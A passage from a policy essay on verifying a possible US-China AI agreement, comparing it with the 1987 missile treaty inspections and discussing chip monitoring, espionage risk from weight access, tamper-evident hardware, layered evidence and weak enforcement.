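In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The two countries could avoid this disagreement by inspecting each other directly. The US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for this than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which doesn't require either country to accept full IAEA safeguards because it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at a plant in Utah, and the United States stationed inspectors at one in Votkinsk, Russia.

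Some monitoring hardware could also switch chips off, which would give a foreign government or an international body power over a country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A government worried about sovereignty might still prefer hardware that can only monitor.

AI inspections carry a greater risk of espionage than arms control inspections. An inspector at the gate of a missile plant learns little about how to build a missile, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Confidential computing and hashes are meant to solve this by letting inspectors learn only whether a model or a record passes a check. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, and even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Since the theft of weights can't be undone, governments should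 probably start with checks that don't require access to them, such as counting chips and monitoring entrances.

China would have good reason to distrust monitoring features inside American chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese ones. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique can adequately assure buyers that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip. Their own design avoids this problem because neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Ansari thinks the standard should be equipment that reveals tampering, since tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic.

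Baker and colleagues propose combining several independent kinds of evidence, including chip features, network taps, power sensors, interviews and intelligence. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance. But a government that controlled the site and could silence its staff might defeat several methods at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to the government.

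Inspections can detect a violation without stopping it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration, and in February 1993 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. If one of them broke an AI agreement, the other would have to respond itself, for example with sanctions or by resuming its own development. That threat would be a weak deterrent if inspectors found the violation only after a secret model had given the violator a lead that nobody could close.
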